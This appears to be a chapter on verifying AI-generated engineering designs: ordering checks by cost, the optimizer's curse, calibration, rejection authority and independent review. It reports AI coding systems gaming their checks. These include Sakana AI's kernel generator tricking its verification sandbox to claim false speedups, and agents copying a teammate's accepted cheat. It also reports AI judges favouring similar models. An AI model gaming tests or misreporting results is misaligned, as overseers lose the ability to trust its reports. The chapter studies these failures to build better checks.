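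The example shows how a ranking can reverse, but it isn't evidence that accelerators fail for this reason, since Janapa Reddi added the data-movement penalty by hand. To test the explanation, a real team would vary the amount of data crossing the interface while keeping the arithmetic the same. If the delay stayed above 8 ms when the traffic fell, something else would be slowing the chip. The book's companion exercise uses a real simulator, SCALE-Sim, and doesn't reproduce the reversal. There, the estimate based on operation count overstated the speed of the largest design because less of the hardware was busy in the simulation than the estimate allowed for.

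### The cheapest order for a series of checks

Suppose a candidate must pass three checks, which cost $1, $100 and $5,000 and reject 80%, 70% and 50% of the candidates they test. The checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another, and testing stops at the first rejection. If the cheapest check comes first, every candidate takes it, 20% go on to the $100 check, and 6% reach the $5,000 check. The expected cost per candidate is

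1 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 5,000 = $321.

In the reverse order, it is

5,000 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 ≈ $5,050.

The same 3% of candidates pass all three checks in either order.

*An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972) recounts how the general solution emerged. In 1959, Price proposed calculating the cost of every possible order and choosing the cheapest, which is laborious because ten checks can be run in more than 3.6 million orders. In 1960, Mitten proved that the cheapest order runs the checks from the smallest to the largest ratio of cost to probability of rejection. Boothroyd and Kadane found the same rule independently, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021).

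Comparing two neighbouring checks, A and B, shows why the rule works. Let their costs be *a* and *b* and their rejection probabilities *r* and *s*. For each candidate that reaches the pair, running A first costs *a* + (1 − *r*)*b* and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*, so A should go first if *a*/*r* is less than *b*/*s*. Swapping the two doesn't affect the cost of any other check, because the same share of candidates survives the pair in either order. Swapping neighbouring checks therefore saves money whenever the first has the larger ratio, and repeated swaps put the ratios in rising order.

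In the example, the ratios are 1.25, about 143, and 10,000, so the cheapest check goes first. But the cheapest check doesn't always have the lowest ratio. A $1 check that rejects only 1% of candidates has a ratio of 100, so it should come after a $20 check that rejects half of them, which has a ratio of 40.

The rule applies when a candidate must pass every check. If passing any one of them is enough, *Sequential testing problem* (2025) explains that the best order ranks checks by cost divided by the probability of passing. Practical constraints can also change the order. A bracket must be printed before it can be load-tested, and a test rig with a high set-up cost may favour testing in batches. If two checks tend to reject the same candidates, the second rejects fewer of those that passed the first than its usual rejection rate suggests.

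### When a cheap check rejects a good design

Mitten's rule minimises cost and assumes that every rejection is correct. Suppose the $1 check rejects 80% of candidates but should reject only 70%, and the other 10% are sound designs rejected by mistake. From 1,000 candidates, the three checks then accept 30 designs at a total cost of $321,000. If the first check made no mistakes, they would accept 45 designs for $481,000. Either way, each accepted design costs about $10,700.

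If the mistakes are random, they do little harm. The company can recover the 15 lost designs by generating 50% more candidates, which is easy when an AI system produces them.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. *Tools as Architecture Environments* points out that a good chip design can look slow because the compiler, the software that translates programs into the chip's instructions, makes poor use of it. A quick check based on that compiler could reject every design with a particular new feature, and generating more candidates would not recover them. The loss would not appear in the ledger, because the rejected designs would never reach the test that could have shown they were good.

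A team can look for such losses by sending some rejected candidates up the ladder anyway, but a small random sample is unlikely to find them. In the example, 15 of the 800 candidates that the first check rejected would have passed everything else. A random sample of ten would include none of the 15 about 83% of the time. Promoting one or two rejected candidates of each distinct type would be more informative.

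*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick check of this kind. Its system writes GPU kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Compiling each kernel for a hardware test takes at least a minute, so AI models first inspect each batch of eight for compilation, memory and numerical errors. The four with the best combined scores go on to the hardware test. This screening raised the success rate in the hardware tests by up to 30%.

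The three AI checks were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate, but the researchers tuned each on only 30 kernels, so these figures are imprecise. Accuracy also combines wrongful rejections with wrongful acceptances, which have different consequences here. Accepting a bad kernel wastes about a minute of hardware time, but a good kernel in the bottom half of its batch is lost.

### Why the best score is usually too good

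A low-fidelity check can be right on average and still mislead someone who uses it to pick a winner. Suppose ten designs are equally good and each score contains some random error. The design with the highest score is then the one whose error most inflates its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose this way should expect their choice to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

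Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best design, and its true quality is no higher. The winner's score must therefore overstate its quality by at least as much as the best design's score overstates its own. Because the scores are unbiased, the best design's overstatement averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

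The size of the effect depends on how many candidates compete. If *F*(*v*) is the probability that one score is below *v*, the probability that *n* independent scores are all below *v* is *F*(*v*)ⁿ. The average value of the highest score is therefore

∫ *v* · *n* · *F*(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹ · *f*(*v*) d*v*,

where *f* is the probability density of a single score. For equally good candidates whose errors follow a bell curve, the integral gives these results, in standard deviations of the error:

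| Number of candidates | Average overstatement by the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The previous section's two teams both reported a stress of 171 MPa, one from three designs and the other from 10,000. Each team selected the design with the lowest estimated stress, which favors designs whose stress the solver underestimated. If the solver's errors have a standard deviation of 5 MPa and all the designs within each team are equally good, the true stress averages about 175 MPa for the first team's bracket and 190 MPa for the second's. The second bracket would probably exceed the acceptance limit of 184 MPa.

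The winning score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, because only estimation error decides which one wins. Smith and Winkler also simulated three candidates whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart. The best candidate won 73% of the time, and the winning score was too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper reported this average as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader noticed the mistake. As the gap between true values grows, the curse therefore fades more slowly than the original paper suggested.

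Errors that all the candidates share add little to the optimizer's curse because they leave the ranking largely unchanged. For example, if the solver applies too small a load, it understates the stress in every bracket by a similar proportion. Comparing the candidates with one another won't reveal this kind of error.

### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as one piece of noisy evidence and combine it with what is already known about designs of that kind. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

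corrected score = *m* + [*b*² / (*b*² + *s*²)] × (score − *m*),

where *m* is the average for designs of that kind, *b* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error. *James-Stein estimator* derives the same fraction for the case where *s* is 1. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores back towards the average.

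Suppose the second team's 10,000 designs have an average stress of 198 MPa, and their true stresses vary by 5 MPa, as much as the errors do. The fraction is then one half, so the corrected stress for the winning bracket is 198 − ½ × 27 = 184.5 MPa. This is just over the limit, although the raw score was 13 MPa below it.

The correction changes what the team should expect from the winner, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a conventional bracket scores 174 MPa with an error of 2 MPa, and an unusual lattice shape scores 171 MPa with an error of 10 MPa. The corrected figures are about 177 and 193 MPa, so the conventional bracket is the better choice. A search that ranks raw scores tends to favour the designs whose performance is hardest to predict.

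Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. They can come partly from a ledger that includes the failures, because the team can use it to calculate the average and spread of all the scores. Subtracting the variance of the error from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of *b*². A team that kept only the winner could not do this. But the team can't get the size of the error from the ledger unless it has also run some of the designs through a better test.

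### Inaccurate proxies and exploited ones

Shrinkage works on random errors. Architecture 2.0 describes a separate problem, in which a search exploits the proxy by moving the design towards whatever the proxy doesn't penalise.

The operation count in the SCALE-Sim exercise was inaccurate but not exploited. It would have exaggerated the speed of the largest design no matter who proposed it, and a better estimate of how busy the hardware would be could largely correct the error. Exploitation requires a search that keeps whatever raises its score. If the simulator ignores contention, which occurs when several parts of a chip compete for the same memory, the search may gradually accumulate designs that would perform badly because of it, even with no intention to cheat. A better proxy helps less here because the search can then exploit the errors that remain.

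The optimizer's curse offers a rough way to tell luck from a weakness in the solver. If errors on ordinary brackets have a standard deviation of 5 MPa, luck alone should make the best of 10,000 look about 19 MPa better than it is. If a physical test shows a gap of 60 MPa, the search has probably found a solver weakness.

Sakana AI had to retract some of its claims for this reason in 2025. In February, it announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Third-party tests also failed to confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the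 company later acknowledged that its method "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI measured the problem later that year. They ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing problems, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. That is still useful, but most of the apparent gain had come from the flawed tasks. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench used only one input configuration per task, so the researchers built a new benchmark that tests each task under several conditions.

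A later study, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), compared its own kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, before the comparison, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and checked it for gaming. If it failed, they checked the next fastest, and so on until one passed or none remained. The fastest kernels need the closest review because false speedups tend to rank near the top.

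Another defence is to put a stronger check inside the search. *Method Roles* describes PrefixRL, an AI system that designs small arithmetic circuits such as adders and scores every candidate with a real synthesis run. This is practical partly because the circuits are small. For larger spaces, some software-tuning programs use a learned model to pick the most promising candidates, measure those on real hardware, and use the results to correct the model before the next round. The search could eventually exploit a stronger check too, so the team should keep at least one test out of the search and use it only on the final candidates.

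### Calibration as a rule for escalation

To calibrate a low-fidelity check, a team runs some designs through both it and a higher-fidelity one and records the differences. Architecture 2.0 bases decisions about *escalation* on the result. Escalation means sending a claim to stronger evidence or a higher authority because the present evidence isn't enough.

*Method Roles* suggests conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose the company has measured the stress in 19 earlier brackets and compared each measurement with the solver's figure. It sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 18th is 12 MPa. If the next bracket is comparable to those 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its error is no more than 12 MPa is therefore at least 18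 in 20, or 90%.

With a limit of 184 MPa, the company could use this range as follows:

| Solver's figure | Range | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 171 MPa | 159 to 183 MPa | Passes this rung |
| 178 MPa | 166 to 190 MPa | Escalate to a better test |
| 200 MPa | 188 to 212 MPa | Reject |

A figure just below the limit isn't enough to pass, because the range extends beyond the limit. The company uses its better tests on the designs for which the cheap check is inconclusive.

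The 90% figure doesn't apply to the bracket in the ledger, even though its score of 171 MPa seems to put it in the first row. The company picked it as the best of 412 candidates, and picking the best score favors candidates whose errors make them look better than they are. The 19 earlier brackets would be a fair comparison only if the company had chosen them through similar searches. Architecture 2.0 recommends a simpler rule, written before the search starts, under which a win on a low-fidelity model always leads to a higher-fidelity test and is never enough to commit to the design.

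Escalation is also necessary when a candidate lies outside the range of the calibration designs. If the 19 brackets had arms between 4 and 8 millimetres thick, their errors are a poor guide to the error for a 2-millimetre arm. An optimiser set to reduce mass will often produce designs outside the calibrated range.

Calibration can also go out of date. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from search queries, and at first its estimates closely matched the official figures. It later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. *Method Roles* attributes this to changes in Google's search system and to a model that had partly learned to detect winter. Frequent comparison with the official figures would have revealed the problem. For the bracket, a new printer or solver version would be a reason to repeat at least some of the measurements.

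Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation can automate some of these choices. It keeps a probabilistic estimate of each possible design's performance and uses it to select both the next candidate and the rung on which to test it. For example, it can select a synthesis run over a tenth simulation if the run is likely to provide more information. These selections depend on the assumed relationship between the rungs, so the team still has to decide in advance which results require a higher-fidelity test.

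### A detailed test of the wrong question

Engineers can reasonably treat the top rung as the truth and every lower rung as an approximation to it when the tests address the same question under the same conditions. If a technician measures 190 MPa in a bracket and the solver calculated 171 MPa for the same load, the company should normally believe the measurement.

A detailed model can get something wrong that a simpler one gets right. Consider a slender column with a fixed base and a free top. If an engineer accidentally fixes the top as well in a finite-element model, the computed buckling load will be about 16 times too high, and refining the mesh will only make that wrong load more precise. Comparing the result with the hand formula for a column with a free top takes a minute and exposes the mistake, so simple checks are worth repeating after a detailed analysis. When the two disagree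 badly, the engineer should find out why before trusting either.

Physical evidence can mislead too. *Tools as Architecture Environments* limits a result to the stated workload, manufacturing process, tool version and design context, even when the chip has passed every sign-off check. Measurements from chips in use can also be ambiguous. If a company installs a new chip and updates its software in the same month, either change could explain a rise in speed.

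Some questions need a different kind of check, not necessarily one higher on the ladder. The shared-memory block in the headset example met its limits partly because it shares on-chip memory with the processor. Units that share memory need rules to keep their copies of the data consistent, and an error in those rules may appear only when several events happen in a rare order. Simulations and prototypes can run for months without producing that order. Engineers can instead use model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified description of the rules can reach. The description leaves out the wires, voltages and temperatures, so by most measures it is less realistic than a prototype. But model checking can rule out an error in the rules as described, which no number of successful prototype runs can do.

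## Rejection authority and the independence of the checker

Model checking can show that a chip's memory rules contain an error, but that finding protects nobody if the team can still send the chip to the factory. A *rejection authority* is a check, person or body whose rejection stops a candidate design, whatever the generator reports in the design's favour.

Suppose the bracket company's solver calculates a stress of 190 MPa for a new candidate, above the limit of 184 MPa. The company can use that figure as a score to rank the candidate against others. If the software also shows a red message but still lets an engineer send the file to the printer, the message is a warning. If an AI reviewer recommends a thicker arm, the engineer may ignore that advice. The solver has rejection authority only if the file cannot go to the printer until the calculated stress is within the limit.

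The same solver can play any of these roles, depending on what the company's procedures require after it returns a result. If a project manager can overrule that result by waiving the limit, the manager holds the authority to reject the design and the solver's result is only advisory.

### What each kind of check can refuse

Architecture 2.0 lists six kinds of check that can hold this authority. Each has gaps, which the last column illustrates.

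| Kind of check | What it can refuse | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and interfaces | A CAD file that won't open; circuit code that doesn't compile | A valid file that describes a useless part |
| Function | A circuit that gives wrong answers in tests | A wrong answer on an input nobody tested; a right answer that comes too late |
| Model and workload | A design whose good score depends on loads outside the model's calibrated range | A kind of failure that the model leaves out |
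| Physical implementation | A chip that exceeds its power budget or can't run at the intended speed | A chip that meets every physical limit but leaks private data |
| Operation | A change that causes faults during a small trial release | A rare fault that doesn't occur during the trial |
| Expert review | A design with too little evidence for the next step | A fault that the reviewers don't know about or have no time to look for |

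Passing one kind of check can't make up for missing another. The bracket could pass a hundred file-format checks and still be too weak. Expert review is the broadest kind of check because reviewers can object to the evidence as well as the design. They can also refuse a request to ignore a tool's warning.

### After a refusal

In Architecture 2.0, a working rejection authority requires the team to know which check applies, what happens to a candidate that fails, and how to record the failure as evidence.

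The book illustrates this with a short script that screens chip designs for a security fault. The script looks for caches and similar structures shared by programs that should not see each other's data. If it finds one, it rejects the circuit code before layout begins, names the structure, and suggests either dividing it or clearing it whenever the chip switches programs. A design that passes moves on to a more rigorous security analysis, because the script doesn't detect every kind of leak.

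After a refusal, the team might discard the candidate, restrict what the generator may change, add a missing load case or make a weaker claim. If 97 brackets buckle too early, for example, setting a minimum arm thickness would be more useful than rejecting them one by one.

The team also needs a rule about resubmission. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad designs, and the generator keeps submitting slightly altered versions of one bad bracket. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The record should therefore link each new version to the earlier rejections, so that a reviewer can see how many attempts failed before one passed.

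### Why a second opinion can add so little

A company might try to catch more bad designs by asking another AI model to review the generator's work. The case for making that reviewer independent has four steps:

1. Checks make mistakes, so some bad candidates pass.
2. A second check helps only if it stops bad candidates that passed the first.
3. Systems that share training data, a model family, an objective, tools, sources of evidence or instructions tend to make the same mistakes.
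4. Agreement between such systems is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is good.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidate designs are good, and a check passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It passes 95 of the 100 good candidates and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only 16% of the 590 that pass are good. The check is right 95% of the time, but most of the candidates it passes are bad because bad candidates are so common.

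If a second check of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, it passes about 90 of the 95 remaining good candidates and about 25 of the 495 bad ones. About 78% of the candidates that pass both checks are good. Each independent check a candidate passes multiplies the odds that it is good by 95/5, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 19 to 99 after one pass, and reach 361 to 99 after two.

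The next table shows how much of this gain remains if the two checks share errors.

| Share of the 495 bad candidates that also pass the second check | Bad candidates left | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 78% |
| 10% | 50 | 65% |
| 25% | 124 | 42% |
| 50% | 248 | 27% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 495 | 16% |

The first four rows assume that the checks make independent mistakes on good candidates, so about 90 good candidates remain. In the last row, the second check repeats every verdict of the first, so 95 remain.

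The second check would look equally good in every row if the company tested it alone, because it always passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of all bad ones. To find out which row applies, the company has to run both checks on the same set of known bad designs and count how many pass both.

Independence can also matter more than accuracy. If a crude second check passes 20% of bad candidates but its errors are independent of the first check's, about 99 bad candidates would remain, and 48% of the survivors would be good. With a more accurate second check that shares half of the first one's false acceptances, only 27% would be good.

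It isn't always obvious what two systems share. The bracket's generator and an AI reviewer could come from different companies but use the same strength data for rolled plate, the same solver, and instructions with the same incorrect load. Architecture 2.0 calls a checker with the generator's blind spots "a second opinion from the same witness" and warns that giving components different names or prompts does not make them independent.

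### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The third step of the argument is empirical, and there is now a good deal of evidence for it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using two collections of multiple-choice answers and a set of résumé ratings. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

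Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, so agreement above the level of random picking doesn't prove that shared training caused the errors. Whatever the cause, a checker will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others', the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

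Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore calculate

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. In a simple version that records only whether each answer is right or wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions. If they actually matched on 91%, the result would be 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

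Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made mistakes more like one another's.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation but did not establish its cause. A more recent study, of computer programs, is closer to engineering. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Voting among five programs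 raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a second check would be most useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. In the original, 27 programmers at two universities, working separately, each wrote a version of the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance predicted. In the repeat, AI agents wrote the programs, and the researchers ran each of the 48 that passed 200 screening tests on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, whereas about 115 such inputs would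 be expected if the programs failed independently.

The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. The most common mistake, made in many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be enormous when the points are almost in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages tested.

Redundancy still helped. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Joint failures here were 3.7 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. If the two checks in the earlier example passed the same bad candidates 3.7 times as often as independent checks would, 92 bad candidates would remain. About half of the survivors would be good, compared with 16% after one check and 78% after two independent checks.

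Adding more models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Letting models see one another's work can make them even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

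### AI judges of engineering designs

*neuralCAD-Edit* (Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy, 2026) compared AI judges with professional CAD users. Ten experienced designers recorded 192 requests for changes to 3D models, such as adding propellers to a drone. Human experts and three AI models carried out the edits. Five experts rated each result, and the AI models rated the results too. An edit counted as accepted if its scores for following the request and for quality were both high enough.

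| Who made the edits | Accepted by human experts | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accepted by Gemini 3 Pro | Accepted by GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 78% | 61% | 99% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 53% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 54% | 73% | 19% |
| GPT 5.2 | 25% | 49% | 93% | 30% |

Gemini accepted 93% of GPT's edits, but the experts accepted only 25%. Even if Gemini accepted every edit that the experts accepted, it must also have accepted roughly nine in ten of those they rejected, so it would have stopped very few of them if used as a gate.

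GPT 5.2 was the best of the three judges, and its acceptance rates for AI edits were fairly close to the experts'. But it rejected more than half of the human edits, most of which the experts considered acceptable.

Gemini accepted more of GPT's edits than its own, so the results don't show a simple preference for a model's own work. Perrett and colleagues suggest that weak visual understanding may explain both the poor edits and the poor judgements. If so, a model that can't detect its own misplaced propeller is unlikely to detect one in another model's edit. Newer models have replaced all three, so the acceptance rates are probably out of date.

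Other studies report much better agreement with people. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026), GPT-5 and human experts gave the same verdict in 93.37% of the cases checked. Agreement may be higher partly because judging whether a generated object matches a description is easier than judging a professional edit. The 93.37% figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 passed designs that the experts failed, which matters most for a gate.

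*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 between an AI judge's scores for engineering solutions and human ratings. Nine students gave the ratings, and they saw the judge's scores while assessing four questions. People tend to give ratings closer to a score they can see, so the correlation is weak evidence that the students would have given similar ratings on their own.

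Hiding a model's earlier answer from it doesn't make the model independent of that answer either. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small vision models to check answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers, and the odds of accepting one were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time.

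A narrower question worked better. The researchers identified one visible difference between two possible answers and had the model record what it saw without knowing which answer the observation would support. This withdrew 24% of the false acceptances, but also 12% of the correct ones. For the bracket, the equivalent would be to measure the gap between the rear bolt and the wall instead of asking whether the design looks right.

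Ordinary geometry software can measure that gap without an AI model's judgement. *MUSE* (2026), a test of AI-generated CAD assemblies, calculates the connections and clearances between parts directly and uses an AI judge only to assess whether the object seems fit for its purpose. The paper lists as a limitation that the AI judge cannot verify real mechanical performance. On present evidence, it is sensible to use the AI judge to flag possible problems and calculations to settle whatever they can.

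### When the checker's author doesn't matter

A checker that has been proved sound never accepts a design that breaks its specification, so it has no false acceptances to share with the generator. This is a good objection to the first step of the argument for independence, which assumes that checks make mistakes. In the earlier example, a sound checker would pass none of the 9,900 bad candidates, provided that "bad" meant breaking the specification. Every design it passed would be good, even if the generator had written the checker.

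Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a deterministic checker can decide whether a design has a formally stated property, however the design was produced. This doesn't require trusting a large, complicated program, because some logic solvers provide a certificate with their verdict that a separate program can check. In some cases, that separate program has itself been proved correct. Even if the solver contained errors or was written by an AI, checking the certificate would still expose a wrong verdict.

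The objection is correct, but it applies to only some of the checks in the first table. There is no proof that a stress solver's result matches a real bracket, or that an AI judge or a human reviewer is sound. The specification can also omit something important, as the next section discusses. If the generator wrote the specification as well as the design, it may have made the same omission in both. The company then needs an independent check of the specification, even if the checker doesn't need one.

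### Independence between organisations

A reviewer who reports to the designer's manager may be reluctant to delay the project, a problem engineering organisations faced long before AI. The National Academies describe independence in software verification as the freedom to work without interference or restraint. NASA divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence, which means that verifiers choose their own methods, report to different managers from the developers, and have a budget the developers do not control.

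Technical independence helps reviewers find faults that earlier work missed. NASA reports that new tools and points of view helped reviewers find problems well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This fits the evidence from AI models, where another reviewer with the same habits adds less than one that works differently.

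Financial independence matters because verification is easy to cut. The National Academies warn that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to reduce verification just when they need more of it. If a NASA project wants to relax the requirement for independent software verification, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance must weigh the justification against the risks, so the project can't remove its checker on its own.

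A checker can find a problem without having the power to stop the work. NASA gives "technical authority" to engineering, safety and health specialists who answer to someone outside the project's management. A disagreement can then go up a separate chain of command, so the manager responsible for the schedule does not decide it alone.

Airborne software has more specific rules. Under DO-178C, the main international standard, independent verification means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the standard's 71 objectives require this independence. Two levels down, where a failure would be less serious, only 5 of 62 do. A tool can sometimes do the independent check, but it may then need formal qualification. Tan explains that the required level depends on how the tool could affect development and how critical the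 software is.

British rules for highway bridges also vary how independent the checker must be according to the risk. Another engineer in the same organisation can check a simple structure, but a separate organisation must check the most complex ones. A company could do the same for AI-generated designs, using another model from the same family to look for obvious errors in early sketches and requiring a separate team to check the design with its own tools before the company orders tooling.

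### A review that was independent in name

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, at the joint where two truss members met the bridge deck. According to Construction Dive, the load on this joint was almost double what FIGG had calculated, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's capacity.

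Florida required an independent check of the design, including its calculations, and a separate firm, Louis Berger, carried one out. But the NTSB found that FIGG itself had hired the firm, which the state had not qualified to review complex concrete bridges. Engineering News-Record reported that the contract was worth $61,000. Construction Dive reported that the budget was too small for Louis Berger to evaluate the joints, one of which contained the fatal error.

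GlobeSt (2019) reports that a state website had listed the reviewer as prequalified because of what officials called a technical error. The officials argued that the companies should have asked for the letter of qualification. A designer who relied on the website would have had an incorrect record of the reviewer's credentials.

A check that doesn't cover a bridge's joints can't detect a bad joint, however independent the reviewer is in other ways. Louis Berger's review could therefore fail even if the firm didn't share FIGG's assumptions or want to please its client. The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause of the collapse.

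There was another chance to stop the project when large cracks appeared at the joint before the collapse. The NTSB also faulted FIGG's lead engineer for failing to recognise the cracks' importance and for not getting an independent review of the repair plan. The Miami Herald quotes the board's finding that every party knew about the cracks and attended a meeting about them on the morning of the collapse. The repair went ahead with workers on the bridge and traffic underneath.

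The NTSB recommended that Florida require a qualified independent review of certain bridges, including their design calculations. A company that uses AI to review designs could easily lose that independence by letting the team that runs the generator choose the reviewing model, write its instructions, decide which files it sees and limit its computing budget. Someone outside that team should make those choices and have the power to hold the design until the reviewer has examined every part that could cause a serious failure.

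## What passing an automatic check proves

Suppose the bracket company wants every new design to leave room for a mechanic to tighten the rear bolt. An engineer turns this into a condition a program can test: at least 12 millimetres must be clear on every side of the bolt head. The program measures 14 millimetres in a new CAD file, so the gate admits the design. Tan, of Queen's University Belfast, has set out what such a pass establishes and tried the scheme on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing.

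### From requirement to checker

The *requirement* is what people need, usually stated in ordinary language. Here, a mechanic must be able to tighten the bolt. The *checkable specification* is the part of the requirement that someone has written as conditions a program can test. It has a stated scope, a version number, and approval from someone with authority. The *checker* is the program that tests those conditions.

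A *sound* checker, as the previous section noted, never accepts a design that breaks the specification. For an input *i*, such as the position of the bolt, and a design *o*, Tan writes the guarantee as

E(*i*, *o*) ⇒ Ŝ(*i*, *o*),

where E means that the gate admits the design and Ŝ means that the design meets the specification. The guarantee holds for each individual design, even if the generator gets 99 brackets out of 100 wrong.

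Soundness restricts only what a checker accepts, so a sound checker may reject good designs. Even a program that rejects everything is sound. Tan therefore wants each gate to have a declared fallback, such as an engineer drawing the part, and its operators to report how often it accepts a design.

The guarantee also assumes valid inputs. A program that compares stresses with a limit can work correctly even when the stresses come from the wrong version of the bracket. The guarantee covers a single piece of work, and Tan does not derive one for a whole workflow or for the safety of the finished product.

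A checker can pass a bad design because the program tests the specification incorrectly or because the specification doesn't capture the requirement. Suppose the specification calls for at least 12 millimetres of clearance around a bolt head that is 16 millimetres across. If the program mistakenly measures from the centre of the head, it will pass a bracket with a reading of 14 millimetres, although the real clearance is only 6. The checker is then unsound, which a programmer can correct. But if a spanner needs 30 millimetres to swing, the corrected program will still admit brackets that no mechanic can fit, because the 12-millimetre minimum is too low.

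### Four kinds of support

Each guarantee depends on conditions that someone must support with evidence. Tan labels each condition with the kind of support it has. The bracket examples here are invented.

| Kind of support | What it consists of | Example for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical proof | The measuring routine can never overstate a gap |
| Data | Trials or measurements, with statistical uncertainty | The checker finished in time on 500 earlier files |
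| Organisational decision | A recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it | The lead engineer approved the 12-millimetre rule |
| Engineering judgement | Tests, reviews or a track record, short of proof | The checker rejected 20 brackets with known faults |

Only a proof fully settles whether its condition holds. The labels make it harder to pass off one kind of support as another. For example, the lead engineer's approval shows that someone took responsibility for the 12-millimetre rule, but it doesn't show that 12 millimetres is enough.

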